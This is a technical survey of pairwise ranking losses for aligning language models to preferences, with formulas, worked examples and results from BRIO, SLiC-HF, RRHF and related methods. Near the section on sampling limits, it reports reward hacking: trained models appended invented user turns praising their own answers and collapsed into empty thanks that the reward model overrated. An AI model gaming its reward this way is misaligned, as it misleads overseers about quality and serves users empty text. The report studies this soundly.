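# Pairwise ranking losses for aligning language models to preferences: margins, length normalisation and likelihood terms

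## Preference data, sequence probabilities and the three-part objective

A pairwise ranking loss is a training objective that compares two responses to the same prompt and penalises a language model unless the better response scores above the worse one. Researchers use such losses to align models with preferences, training them to favour the outputs that people, or an automatic substitute for people, judge better. They usually sample several responses to a prompt, rank them, and train the model to give higher-ranked responses higher probabilities. Modern versions grew out of work on text summarisation in 2022, and from 2023 they also served as a substitute for reinforcement learning that needed less computation.

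The designer of a pairwise ranking loss has to decide how large a gap to require between the scores of two responses, whether to correct for their length, and whether to add an ordinary likelihood term so that the model keeps producing good text. The gap, the length correction and the likelihood term all use the probability that the model gives to a whole response.

### The probability of a response

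A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these step probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 once the first is in place, and the third 0.2 after those two:

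$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

A product of several hundred such numbers is too small for a computer to handle reliably, so programmers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.4 + \ln 0.2 = -0.69 - 0.92 - 1.61 = -3.22 = \ln 0.04$$

This sum is the *sequence log-probability*. In general form, with x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the *policy* (the usual name for the language model under training), it is

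$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and y with the subscript <t stands for the tokens before position t. No probability exceeds 1, so no term in the sum exceeds 0, and each extra token can only lower the total or leave it where it was.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on prompts that are each paired with a target text, the *gold response*, and raises the probability of that text. Its loss is the negative sequence log-probability of the gold response. If the three tokens above were the gold response, the loss would be 3.22, and training would raise their joint probability from 0.04.

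No other response appears in that formula. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so raising the gold response's probability lowers the total for the others, but the loss does not depend on how that decrease is divided among them. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *BRIO*, a model with zero loss gives the gold summary all the probability and every other summary none, however good it may be. Many gold responses per prompt would help, because the model could learn from their relative frequencies which kinds of answer are better. But most datasets offer only one, as Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, so the ranking of the other responses depends on how the model happens to generalise.

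It generalises poorly, at least in the models that these groups tested. Liu and colleagues used BART, a pre-trained model then standard for summarisation, to generate several candidate summaries of each news article. They picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the gold summary, and checked which of the two BART assigned the higher probability. It was the better one only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the best candidates averaged 54.0 on ROUGE-1 and the worst 33.5.

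Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, ran a similar check on dialogue, using pairs of answers that human labellers had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. LLaMA and Alpaca, two open models with 7 billion parameters, gave the preferred answer the higher average log-probability per token in only about 45% of pairs. Label noise may explain some of the shortfall, since even a model trained on this task agreed with the labels only 68.5% of the time. Results from such small, old models are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument from the formula doesn't depend on these results.

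Zhao and colleagues also note that text produced by beam search gets worse beyond some beam width. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends each of them, so a wider beam should find more probable text. If more probable text were also better, widening the beam would improve the output.

The quality of the gold responses also limits what SFT can achieve by imitation. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that gold summaries often come from web pages and may be mediocre. When they showed raters four summaries for each of 100 Reddit posts, the raters chose a preference-trained model's summary as best 73% of the time, the gold summary 13% and the SFT model's 5%. The preference-trained model's summaries were longer, but their advantage held among summaries of similar length.

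### Preference pairs and reward models

Comparisons between responses supply what SFT lacks. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a *chosen* response and a *rejected* one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) remark in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank four to nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The ranking need not come from people. Liu and colleagues ranked by ROUGE, and *BRIDO* (2025), a later summarisation method, ranks summaries with less hallucination higher.

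Human rankings are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labellers judged independently, this rate would mean that each labeller picked the majority favourite about 84% of the time.

A *reward model* condenses such data into a number. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single score r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. Since labellers supply choices and never scores, the training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

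$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction.

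Fitting the reward model means maximising the probability of the labellers' choices, which is the same as minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This pairwise ranking loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 at a difference of 1 and 0.05 at a difference of 3. If the policy's own log-probabilities replace the rewards, the same expression trains the policy directly. Work on preference training still starts from this formula, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) does.

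*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) argues that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one response is preferred to another, but not how much better it is. A pair whose losing response has a clumsy phrase can carry the same label as a pair whose losing response has a dangerous error.

### Reinforcement learning and its cost

After SFT and reward modelling, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy on its own responses. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so trainers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the SFT model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average log-ratio between the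 probabilities that the two models assign to the policy's own outputs. Yuan and colleagues count four models that this setup typically keeps in memory: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the penalty, and a value model. The value model estimates the expected reward for an unfinished response, which PPO uses as a baseline when evaluating the result.

*SLiC-HF* estimates that PPO has to hold four times the policy's parameters in memory, while a ranking loss only has to hold the policy itself. That estimate assumes models of equal size. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, so the real multiple can be lower. PPO is also slower, because it needs fresh samples from the current policy and every batch of text has to wait for the previous update. With a ranking loss, all the candidates can be sampled and ranked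 in parallel before training, and each training step then takes about as long as in fine-tuning.

In a human evaluation on Reddit summaries, raters preferred a 770-million-parameter model trained with a ranking loss to a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons. However, the smaller model's training also used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, and its summaries were about four words longer. At matched length, the two methods performed about equally well.

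### The general objective

Most of these losses fit one template. The *score* of a response is its sequence log-probability divided by its length to some power α, the *length exponent*:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0 the score is the plain sum, and with α = 1 it is the average per token. The *gap* between two responses is the difference of their scores under the current model. The objective is then

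$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{y_i \succ y_j} \ell\big(s(y_i) - s(y_j),\; m\big) \;-\; w \, \log \pi(y^{+} \mid x)$$

The sum runs over all pairs in which candidate i ranks above candidate j. The function ℓ penalises a gap that is too small relative to m, the *target margin*. In the last term, y⁺ is a good response and w is the weight on its likelihood.

Two choices of ℓ are the most common. The *hinge loss* is max(0, m − gap), which is zero once the gap reaches m. The *logistic loss* is −log σ(β(gap − m)), where the *scale* β controls how sharply the loss changes with the gap. This loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero. With m = 0 and β = 1, it is the reward-model loss with scores in place of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also applies a logistic loss, to log-probabilities measured relative to a frozen copy of the model.

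*Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses every part of the template: a hinge loss whose target margin grows with the distance in rank, a length exponent, and a likelihood term on the dataset's own response. *SLiC-HF* is simpler, with α = 0 and a constant target margin of 1.

The target margin m is the score gap at which a pair's hinge loss reaches zero. The three-token response has probability 0.04, and a worse candidate has probability 0.02, or log-probability −3.91. With α = 0, the gap between them is 0.69. With m = 0 the loss is zero, although the model is only twice as likely to write the better response as the worse one. With m = 1 the loss is 0.31, and it stays above zero until the better response is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the worse one.

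Length matters because each additional token adds a negative log-probability to the sum. Six tokens at a probability of 0.5 each add up to −4.16, below the −3.22 of the three-token response, even though the model is more confident in each token on average (−0.69 against −1.07). The short response therefore ranks first with α = 0 and the long one with α = 1. The average is harder to interpret because, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a length-normalised quantity is no longer strictly a probability.

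The ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so with α = 0, subtracting 5 from both scores in a pair makes both responses about 150 times less probable without changing the loss. The likelihood term, −w log π(y⁺ | x), penalises this drop in the preferred response's probability. Liu and colleagues included such a term because a model they had tuned on the ranking loss alone could no longer be used to generate text. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues use it for roughly the same purpose as PPO's KL penalty, but without needing a second copy of the SFT weights.

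### Words and letters that change meaning

"Reference" can mean a text or a model. In *BRIO*, the reference summary is the human-written target. For Rafailov and colleagues, the reference policy is a frozen model, normally the SFT model. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), uses both "reference sequences" and "reference model" within a few lines, and the subscript "ref" marks a text in *SLiC-HF* but a model in DPO. This report uses *reference model* only for the frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and calls the target text the *gold response*.

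"Margin" is also ambiguous. In *SimPO* (2024), a preference-tuning method that needs no reference model, the target reward margin is a constant that the designer picks. In *ORPO* (2024), which merges SFT and preference training into one stage, the margin is the distance between chosen and rejected log-probabilities observed during training. We call the constant the *target margin* m and the distance the *gap*. When a training chart shows a rising "reward margin", the gap is growing and m is unchanged.

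The notation varies as much as the terminology. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some code uses "beta" for the weight of a loss term rather than for the scale. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes the SimPO loss with a constant γ subtracted after scaling, so γ equals βm. The table translates the main cases.

| Quantity | Symbol | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin | m | δ, and in one place β, in *SLiC-HF*; λ in Liu and colleagues and in Wang and colleagues; γ/β in *SimPO* |
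| Length exponent | α | α in Liu and colleagues and in Wang and colleagues; β in *BRIDO* |
| Scale in the logistic loss | β | β in Rafailov and colleagues and in *SimPO* |
| Weight of the likelihood term | w | λ in *SLiC-HF* and in Wang and colleagues; 1/γ in Liu and colleagues, who put their weight γ on the ranking loss instead |

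## Building a ranking loss over sampled responses

The trainer usually starts from an SFT model, samples several responses to each training prompt, ranks them from best to worst, and continues training the model with a hinge loss on pairs of these responses.

### Sampling the candidates

The candidates should differ in quality, since the model learns little from a ranking of near-identical texts. Plain beam search often returns texts that differ in only a few words. *Diverse beam search* splits the beams into groups and penalises tokens that other groups have already chosen. *Nucleus sampling* draws each token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the next token could be one of four, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and p is 0.9, the method draws only from the first three.

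The choice of decoding method seems to matter less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues compared plain beam search, nucleus sampling and diverse beam search for Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), the ranking method they proposed in 2022. Training raised average ROUGE on four summarisation datasets, relative to the SFT model, by 3.70% with candidates from plain beam search, 3.51% with nucleus sampling and 3.26% with diverse beam search. Yuan and colleagues got mixed results with RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), their method for dialogue. Plain beam search beat diverse beam search when they trained LLaMA and roughly tied with it when they trained Alpaca, where random sampling did best.

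Sampling more candidates per prompt helps only up to a point. SLiC-HF, the 2023 version of SLiC for human feedback, normally uses eight. When Zhao and colleagues raised this to 64, the win rate (the share of the model's summaries that a separate ranking model prefers to the gold summary) rose from 86.2% to 86.4%. Wang and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 candidates for emotional-support dialogue and found that quality first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to large sets containing many candidates that differ only slightly, which the model may rank wrongly.

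The candidates can also come from a dataset of human comparisons, which already contains ranked pairs. Training on these pairs directly avoids the need for sampling or a ranking model. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models. The ranking loss fell as expected, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Training converged reliably when the candidates came from the SFT model. The researchers suspect that the other models' summaries were too unlike the policy's. Direct training still reached a win rate of 82.9% when they used the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, so they recommend it for quick experiments. However, picking the checkpoint this way still requires a ranking model.

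### Ranking the candidates

Any procedure that sorts texts can supply the ranking. BRIO, the 2022 method of Liu and colleagues, ranks candidate summaries by their ROUGE overlap with the gold summary. This takes little compute, but it trains the model on the same measure later used to evaluate it. SLiC avoids this by using the model's own internal representations. It takes the decoder's vectors for each token of the candidate and the gold response, compares spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens by cosine similarity, and combines the best matches into one number. Training directly on the evaluation measure gave almost no advantage in this test, as average ROUGE rose by 3.26% with the ROUGE ranking and by 3.20% with the internal one.

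Both rankings need a gold response and favour candidates that resemble it. SLiC-HF instead ranks candidates with one of two models trained on human comparisons. A reward model reads the source text with one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the score. A ranking model reads the source text with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. Zhao and colleagues trained both models with 11 billion parameters. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model matched the human choice 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%. They had expected the ranking model to do better because people had also judged the summaries in pairs.

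A ranking model compares candidates in a knockout tournament. With four candidates, it compares the first two, then the other two, then the two winners. These three comparisons yield three training pairs, whereas a full ranking would yield six. For n candidates, the tournament yields n − 1 pairs, and every candidate except the overall winner is the worse member of exactly one pair.

The policy trained on pairs from the ranking model reached a win rate of 86.2%, against 82.4% for the policy trained on pairs from the reward model. The ranking model also computed these win rates, which gives the first policy an advantage, but human raters found a difference in the same direction. They preferred the first policy's summaries to PPO's in 66% of comparisons and the second policy's in 56%, and the second result was not statistically significant.

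Most of these methods keep the order of the candidates and discard the scores that produced it. Wang and colleagues argue for this because nobody knows the right way to convert the share of people who find a response helpful into a score. A response that 20% of people find helpful perhaps deserves a score close to 0 rather than 0.2, but the conversion doesn't change which candidate comes first.

### A hinge loss on every pair

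Number the candidates from best to worst, so that candidate i ranks above candidate j whenever i < j. BRIO's ranking loss, which several later methods copied or simplified, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; m_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\big), \qquad m_{ij} = (j-i)\,m$$

Here s_i is the score of candidate i, and m is the target margin between neighbours in the ranking. Liu and colleagues used 16 candidates per article, which gives 120 pairs.

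If a pair's gap is below its target margin, its loss is m_ij − s_i + s_j. The derivatives follow directly:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial s_i} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial s_j} = +1 \qquad \text{if } s_i - s_j < m_{ij}$$

Both derivatives are zero if the gap exceeds the target margin, so the pair has no effect until another update reduces its gap below the margin. If the gap is smaller than the margin, gradient descent raises the better response's score and lowers the worse one's.

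As an example, three candidates, A, B and C, are ranked from best to worst. They have 40, 10 and 20 tokens and log-probabilities of −48, −15 and −18. With α = 1, each score is the average log-probability per token, which gives −1.2, −1.5 and −0.9. The policy scores C highest, although it is the worst candidate. With m = 0.1, the target margin is 0.1 between adjacent candidates and 0.2 between A and C.

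| Pair | Gap | Target margin | Loss | Gradient on the better score | Gradient on the worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| B, C | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1 | +1 |

The total loss is 1.2, and the gradient is −1 on A's score, −1 on B's and +2 on C's. A and B are each the better response in one violated pair, and C is the worse response in both. In general, the upward push on a candidate's score equals the number of violated pairs in which it is the better response minus the number in which it is the worse.

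The size of a violation does not affect the size of its gradient, so the pairs B, C and A, C contribute gradients of the same size even though B, C is further from its target. RRHF uses the same loss with m = 0, which would give pair losses of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 here and the same gradient.

Suppose that the three scores could move independently. The table follows them through two gradient steps of size 0.1 and one of size 0.05.

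| | A | B | C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.20 | −1.50 | −0.90 | 1.2 |
| After step 1 | −1.10 | −1.40 | −1.10 | 0.6 |
| After step 2 | −1.00 | −1.30 | −1.30 | 0.1 |
| After step 3 | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.35 | 0 |

A stops moving after the second step, because it then leads both other candidates by more than the target margin. The third step only separates B from C. After that, the ranking loss has no effect on these candidates.

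In a real policy, all three scores depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises A's score also tends to raise the scores of other candidates with similar wording. C's score may therefore fall by less than the gradient suggests, or even rise. With α = 1, the gradient on each score is divided equally among the response's tokens, so each of A's 40 tokens receives 1/40 of A's gradient and each of B's 10 tokens receives 1/10 of B's.

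### The listwise softmax

A loss can also treat the ranking as a whole. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which Song and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a softmax over the candidates in place of separate pairs. In its basic form, with the average log-probability per token as the score, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

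The first term compares the best candidate with the whole set. The second term leaves out the best candidate and compares the runner-up with the rest, and so on down the list. With only two candidates, the formula reduces to the logistic loss with β = 1 and m = 0.

For A, B and C, the softmax gives A a 32% chance of coming first, and B a 35% chance of beating C once A is out. The loss is −ln 0.32 − ln 0.35, or about 2.17, and the gradients on the three scores are −0.68, −0.41 and +1.08. These have the same signs as the hinge gradients, but B now gets a weaker upward push than A. The first term pushes B's score down to raise A's chance of coming first, even though A already leads B by more than the hinge loss's target margin.

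The PRO loss also keeps widening gaps between scores after the hinge loss has reached zero. At the scores in the last row of the table above, the hinge loss is zero but the PRO loss is still 1.55. Three equal scores would give 1.79, so by this measure the candidates have barely separated. This is because per-token scores lie close together, and a gap of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of only 1.28 inside the softmax. Whether further widening is desirable depends on how reliable the ranking is, since the PRO loss also keeps widening the gaps between responses that are ranked in the wrong order.

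### From word overlap to human preferences

BRIO produced the first strong results in this line of work. Liu and colleagues trained BART with the ranking loss and a likelihood term, which raised its rate of ranking the best candidate summary above the worst from 54.8% to 79.6%. On the harder task of ranking a full set of 16 candidates written by another model, PEGASUS, the correlation between BART's ranking and the ROUGE ranking rose from 0.12 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model had learned to recognise very bad summaries but was still weak at finer distinctions.

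That was enough to improve the model's own summaries. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 47.8 on the CNN/DailyMail news dataset and from 55.8 to 57.8 on New York Times articles. On XSum, which has shorter summaries from the BBC, the starting model was PEGASUS and ROUGE-1 rose from 47.5 to 49.1.

BRIO also fixed the problem of wider beams producing worse summaries. When Liu and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 44.3 to 42.8, whereas BRIO's rose from 47.8 to 48.2, so summaries that BRIO assigned higher probability were now slightly better.

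Since ROUGE both ranked the candidates and graded the result, some of BRIO's gain could have come from exploiting quirks of the measure. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained another version with candidates ranked by BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's representations. This version scored 47.5 on ROUGE-1, almost as high as the original. They also found a clear example of ranking removing a habit learned through SFT. In CNN/DailyMail's test set, 331 of 11,490 gold summaries contain the words "click here", left over from web links. BART wrote the phrase in 96 of its summaries. BRIO never did, probably because candidates containing it rarely scored well on ROUGE.

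SLiC simplified the method later in 2022. It draws pairs at random from the candidates, uses the same target margin for every pair, and compares plain log-probabilities (α = 0). In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this hinge loss did slightly better than three alternatives, including BRIO's. Besides summarisation, they tested SLiC on question answering, question generation and turning structured data into text, and reported gains for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. SLiC-HF then based the ranking on human judgement, and RRHF did the same for dialogue.

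For RRHF, Yuan and colleagues used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. They added four samples from the starting model and ranked all six responses with an openly available reward model. The loss adds a likelihood term, with weight 1, on the response with the highest reward. The dataset's chosen responses have an average reward of −1.24, and its rejected ones −1.48. Alpaca scored −1.18 before training. After training it scored −1.03 with PPO, −1.03 with RRHF on diverse beam candidates, and −0.96 with RRHF on randomly sampled ones.

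Human evaluators preferred RRHF's answers to PPO's 27 times, preferred PPO's 25 times and called 48 ties. Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as better than PPO, but a difference of two wins is too small to treat as anything but a draw. The PPO runs also used settings that others had chosen for a different 6-billion-parameter model, so more tuning might have improved PPO's results. The comparison still favours the ranking loss, because it reached the same quality with less memory and hardly any tuning.

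Wang and colleagues kept BRIO's loss but changed the source of the ranking. They were concerned that a majority vote among annotators hides disagreement, since a reply that comforts one person may upset another. Their preference model, d-PM, uses the judgements of a few annotators to estimate how acceptable a response would be to people in general. The share of annotators who accept a response serves as a prior. Training multiplies this prior by the model's current prediction for that response and divides by the average prediction over the dataset.

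Suppose that three of four annotators accept a reply, the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.6, and that probability averages 0.8 over all replies. The weight for "acceptable" is 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.56, and the weight for "unacceptable" is 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.50. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a training target of 0.53 for "acceptable", well below the annotators' 0.75. Because approval is so common in this imagined dataset, a vote against a reply is more informative than a vote in favour.

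Wang and colleagues then used d-PM to rank ten candidates per prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. Human raters gave the original model 2.60 out of 5 for overall quality and the trained model 2.64. Their estimates of how many people a reply would help rose from 2.69 to 2.78. A majority-vote preference model in the same pipeline reached 2.76. With only 100 rated responses, these figures can't show that modelling disagreement is better than taking a majority vote.

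They also trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. Its BLEU-1 score (a measure of word overlap) fell from 20.4 to 11.8, whereas training with the ranking loss raised it to 21.6. Because the score fell so far below its starting point, the reinforcement learning run had probably gone wrong, so the result is little evidence about the method in general.

### Ranking compared with imitating the best candidate

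A simpler way to use ranked candidates is to run SFT on the best one. If that worked equally well, the ranking loss would be unnecessary. Both SLiC-HF and RRHF tested this alternative.

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues measured a win rate of 45.0% for the SFT model. Fine-tuning it further on the best of eight candidates, chosen by the ranking model, raised the win rate to 65.4%, while using the ranking loss on candidates from the SFT model raised it to 86.2%. In a four-way human evaluation, raters preferred a ranking-trained model's summaries 73% of the time and the best-candidate model's summaries only 5% of the time.

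When Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca with RRHF's likelihood term on the best response but without the ranking loss, Alpaca's average reward rose from −1.18 to −1.14. The full loss raised it to −1.03, so the ranking loss accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain.

The example shows a likely reason. The ranking loss directly lowers the score of C, the bad candidate that the policy scores highest, while SFT on A does not.

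### How far the samples limit the result

A model trained on ranked candidates can learn little about responses much better than the best candidate. To measure how close an RRHF model comes to the best candidates, Yuan and colleagues recorded the average reward of the training candidates, the average reward of the best candidate for each prompt, and the reward of the trained model. In the last three rows of the table below, the candidates include samples from the model as well as the dataset's two responses, and each new round samples from the previous round's model. Training starts from Alpaca in every row.

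| Candidates | Average candidate | Best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset responses only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Own samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Both, round 1 | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Both, round 2 | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Both, round 3 | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first three rows, the trained model comes within 0.07 of the best candidate. Alpaca could reach a similar reward without any training by writing four answers to each prompt and submitting the best, which scored −0.97. RRHF trains the model to get most of that benefit from a single answer, so Yuan and colleagues call it a "best-of-n learner". Sample quality also explains the differences between starting models. LLaMA and Alpaca reached the same reward when both trained on the dataset's responses, but LLaMA did much worse when trained on its own poor samples.

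In later rounds, the best candidate's reward rises much faster than the trained model's, partly because the two were scored differently. Some models had learned to raise their reward by following the answer with an invented user turn that praised it. Yuan and colleagues cut these additions when they tested a model but not when they scored the training candidates. They report that without this cut, test rewards stay close to those of the best candidates. So part of the best candidates' apparent progress probably comes from invented praise. Human raters did see some real progress, preferring the second-round model to the first-round model in 10 comparisons and rating the other 90 as ties.

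Sampling during training made the problem much worse. Yuan and colleagues refreshed the sampling model every 32 training steps, so that the policy learned from its own latest responses, as in PPO. The average reward rose to 0.34, far above any other model's, but the policy now answered with friendly, empty strings of thanks and offers of further help, whatever the question. The responses' perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, rose from about 15 to 64.

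When the candidates are fixed, a flaw in the reward model does limited damage because it can only misorder existing texts. When the policy samples new candidates during training, it can shift towards texts that the reward model overrates and then train on them. Adding a KL penalty brought perplexity down to 20 and left the reward at −0.86, still better than PPO's. But the penalty requires keeping a reference model in memory and tuning a weight, both of which RRHF was designed to avoid.

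### Work since 2025

A later paper, *BRIDO*, questions the use of gold summaries to rank candidates in BRIO's loss. In CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the gold summary is a highlight or an opening sentence that accompanied the article, and it often contains facts that the article doesn't mention. A model that learns to resemble such summaries also learns to add unsupported facts. On an automatic test of factual consistency, scored out of 5, gold summaries from CNN/DailyMail scored 3.46, BRIO's summaries 4.07 and those of the original BART 4.55.

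BRIDO therefore ranks each candidate mainly by its ROUGE overlap with the other candidates. This assumes that candidates will agree on correct facts, while invented facts will differ between candidates. The best-performing version generates 32 candidates and averages two numbers for each: its mean overlap with the other 31 and its overlap with the gold summary. GPT-4 rated the trained models' summaries for consistency with the source. BRIDO's ratings were 6.25% higher than BRIO's on XSum (3.91 against 3.68) and 3.82% higher on CNN/DailyMail (4.62 against 4.45).

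The change in ranking explains only part of this improvement. When *BRIDO* ranked by the gold summary alone and kept its other settings, the ratings were 3.77 and 4.52. The new ranking raised these by only about 4% and 2%. *BRIDO* did not include a human evaluation.

The assumption can fail because all the candidates come from one model, so their errors are not independent. An error that the model makes consistently would appear in most of the candidates, and the ranking would favour it. Candidates from several models would test the assumption better, and *BRIDO* suggests this as future work. The experiments also cover only encoder-decoder models of the BRIO era, although the loss would work with current language models.

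In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically how the sampled responses affect DPO. DPO uses a logistic loss, but two of their results are also relevant to hinge losses. The first is that two policies can have the same DPO loss and behave quite differently on responses outside the training pairs, because the loss depends only on the responses in those pairs. The same is true of a hinge loss over sampled candidates. Training can end with a loss of zero even though the policy has received no direct information about a very good or very bad response that was never sampled.

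Their second result concerns responses that do appear in the data. One gradient step raises the probability of such a response if it beats the responses it is paired with more often than the policy's current scores imply, and lowers it if it wins less often than they imply. For example, a good response that wins 80% of its comparisons gains probability if the scores imply 60%, but loses probability if they imply 90%. The change is also larger for responses that appear more often in the data, which is why a larger share of good samples strengthens the training signal for good responses. The hinge loss follows a cruder version of this rule, in which the update to a candidate depends on the number of its violated pairs rather than on a difference between two rates.

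Kim and colleagues conclude that trainers should include more high-quality responses and sample again from the improved policy after each round. RRHF collapsed under online sampling, but the two studies make different assumptions about the reward. Kim and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes the true reward is available, which has no flaws for the policy to exploit. Yuan and colleagues had only a learned reward model, and their policy came to exploit its flaws within one training run. Repeated sampling therefore seems useful as long as the reward model remains reliable on the new responses, or a KL penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model scores reliably.

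The result about a single step also treats each response as separate from the others. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model on one preference pair, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, as predicted. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable, although it was not in the pair. With many pairs in the dataset, these side effects added up, and many chosen responses became less probable.

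## The margin: how large a gap the loss demands

BRIO, SLiC and RRHF use the same hinge loss with different target margins, so each stops widening the gap between two responses at a different point. DPO and its successors use smooth losses, in which a margin usually changes the strength of the training signal without switching it off.

### Four margins for a hinge loss

RRHF sets the target margin to zero, so a policy that gives every candidate the same score has a ranking loss of zero even though it has learned no ranking. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin used in BRIO because they got good results without it and tuning it took too much time. RRHF's likelihood term can still raise the best response above the others after the ranking loss reaches zero.

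Besides SLiC's constant margin and BRIO's rank-based one, Zhao and colleagues tested a margin proportional to the difference in quality between the two candidates, measuring quality by similarity to the gold response.

The table applies the four rules to the candidates A, B and C from the previous section, whose scores are −1.2, −1.5 and −0.9. For the last rule, suppose their quality ratings are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20 and the margin is 0.4 times the difference in ratings.

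| Rule | Margin A, B | Margin A, C | Margin B, C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Proportional to rank difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| Proportional to quality difference | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.12 |

The gradient is the same in all four rows because C violates the same two pairs under each rule. The rules differ only in where training stops. If the scores moved independently and in small steps, training with a zero margin would end with B and C tied at −1.25. Training with BRIO's rule ended with B ahead of C by 0.1.

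If the loss covers all pairs, BRIO's margin and a constant margin give zero loss on exactly the same sets of scores. With ten candidates, BRIO's loss requires the top candidate to lead the bottom one by nine units of margin. A constant margin requires only one unit between those two, but it also requires one unit between each pair of neighbours, and these nine gaps add up to nine units.

If the top candidate leads the bottom one by five units, the constant rule no longer pushes them apart, but BRIO's rule still does. BRIO's rule therefore puts more of the training signal on pairs that are far apart in rank, whose order is also least likely to be wrong.

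A margin based on the difference in rated quality requires almost no separation between candidates with nearly equal ratings. This is sensible if the ratings are accurate, but it makes the loss depend on the size of rating differences as well as their order.

### SLiC's comparison of losses

Zhao and colleagues compared losses that use constant, quality-based and rank-based margins with a fourth loss that has no margin. This *reward loss* maximises the average quality of the candidates, weighted by the policy's normalised probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02 and qualities of 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are two thirds and one third, and the average is 0.5. Shifting probability to the better candidate raises the average towards 0.6.

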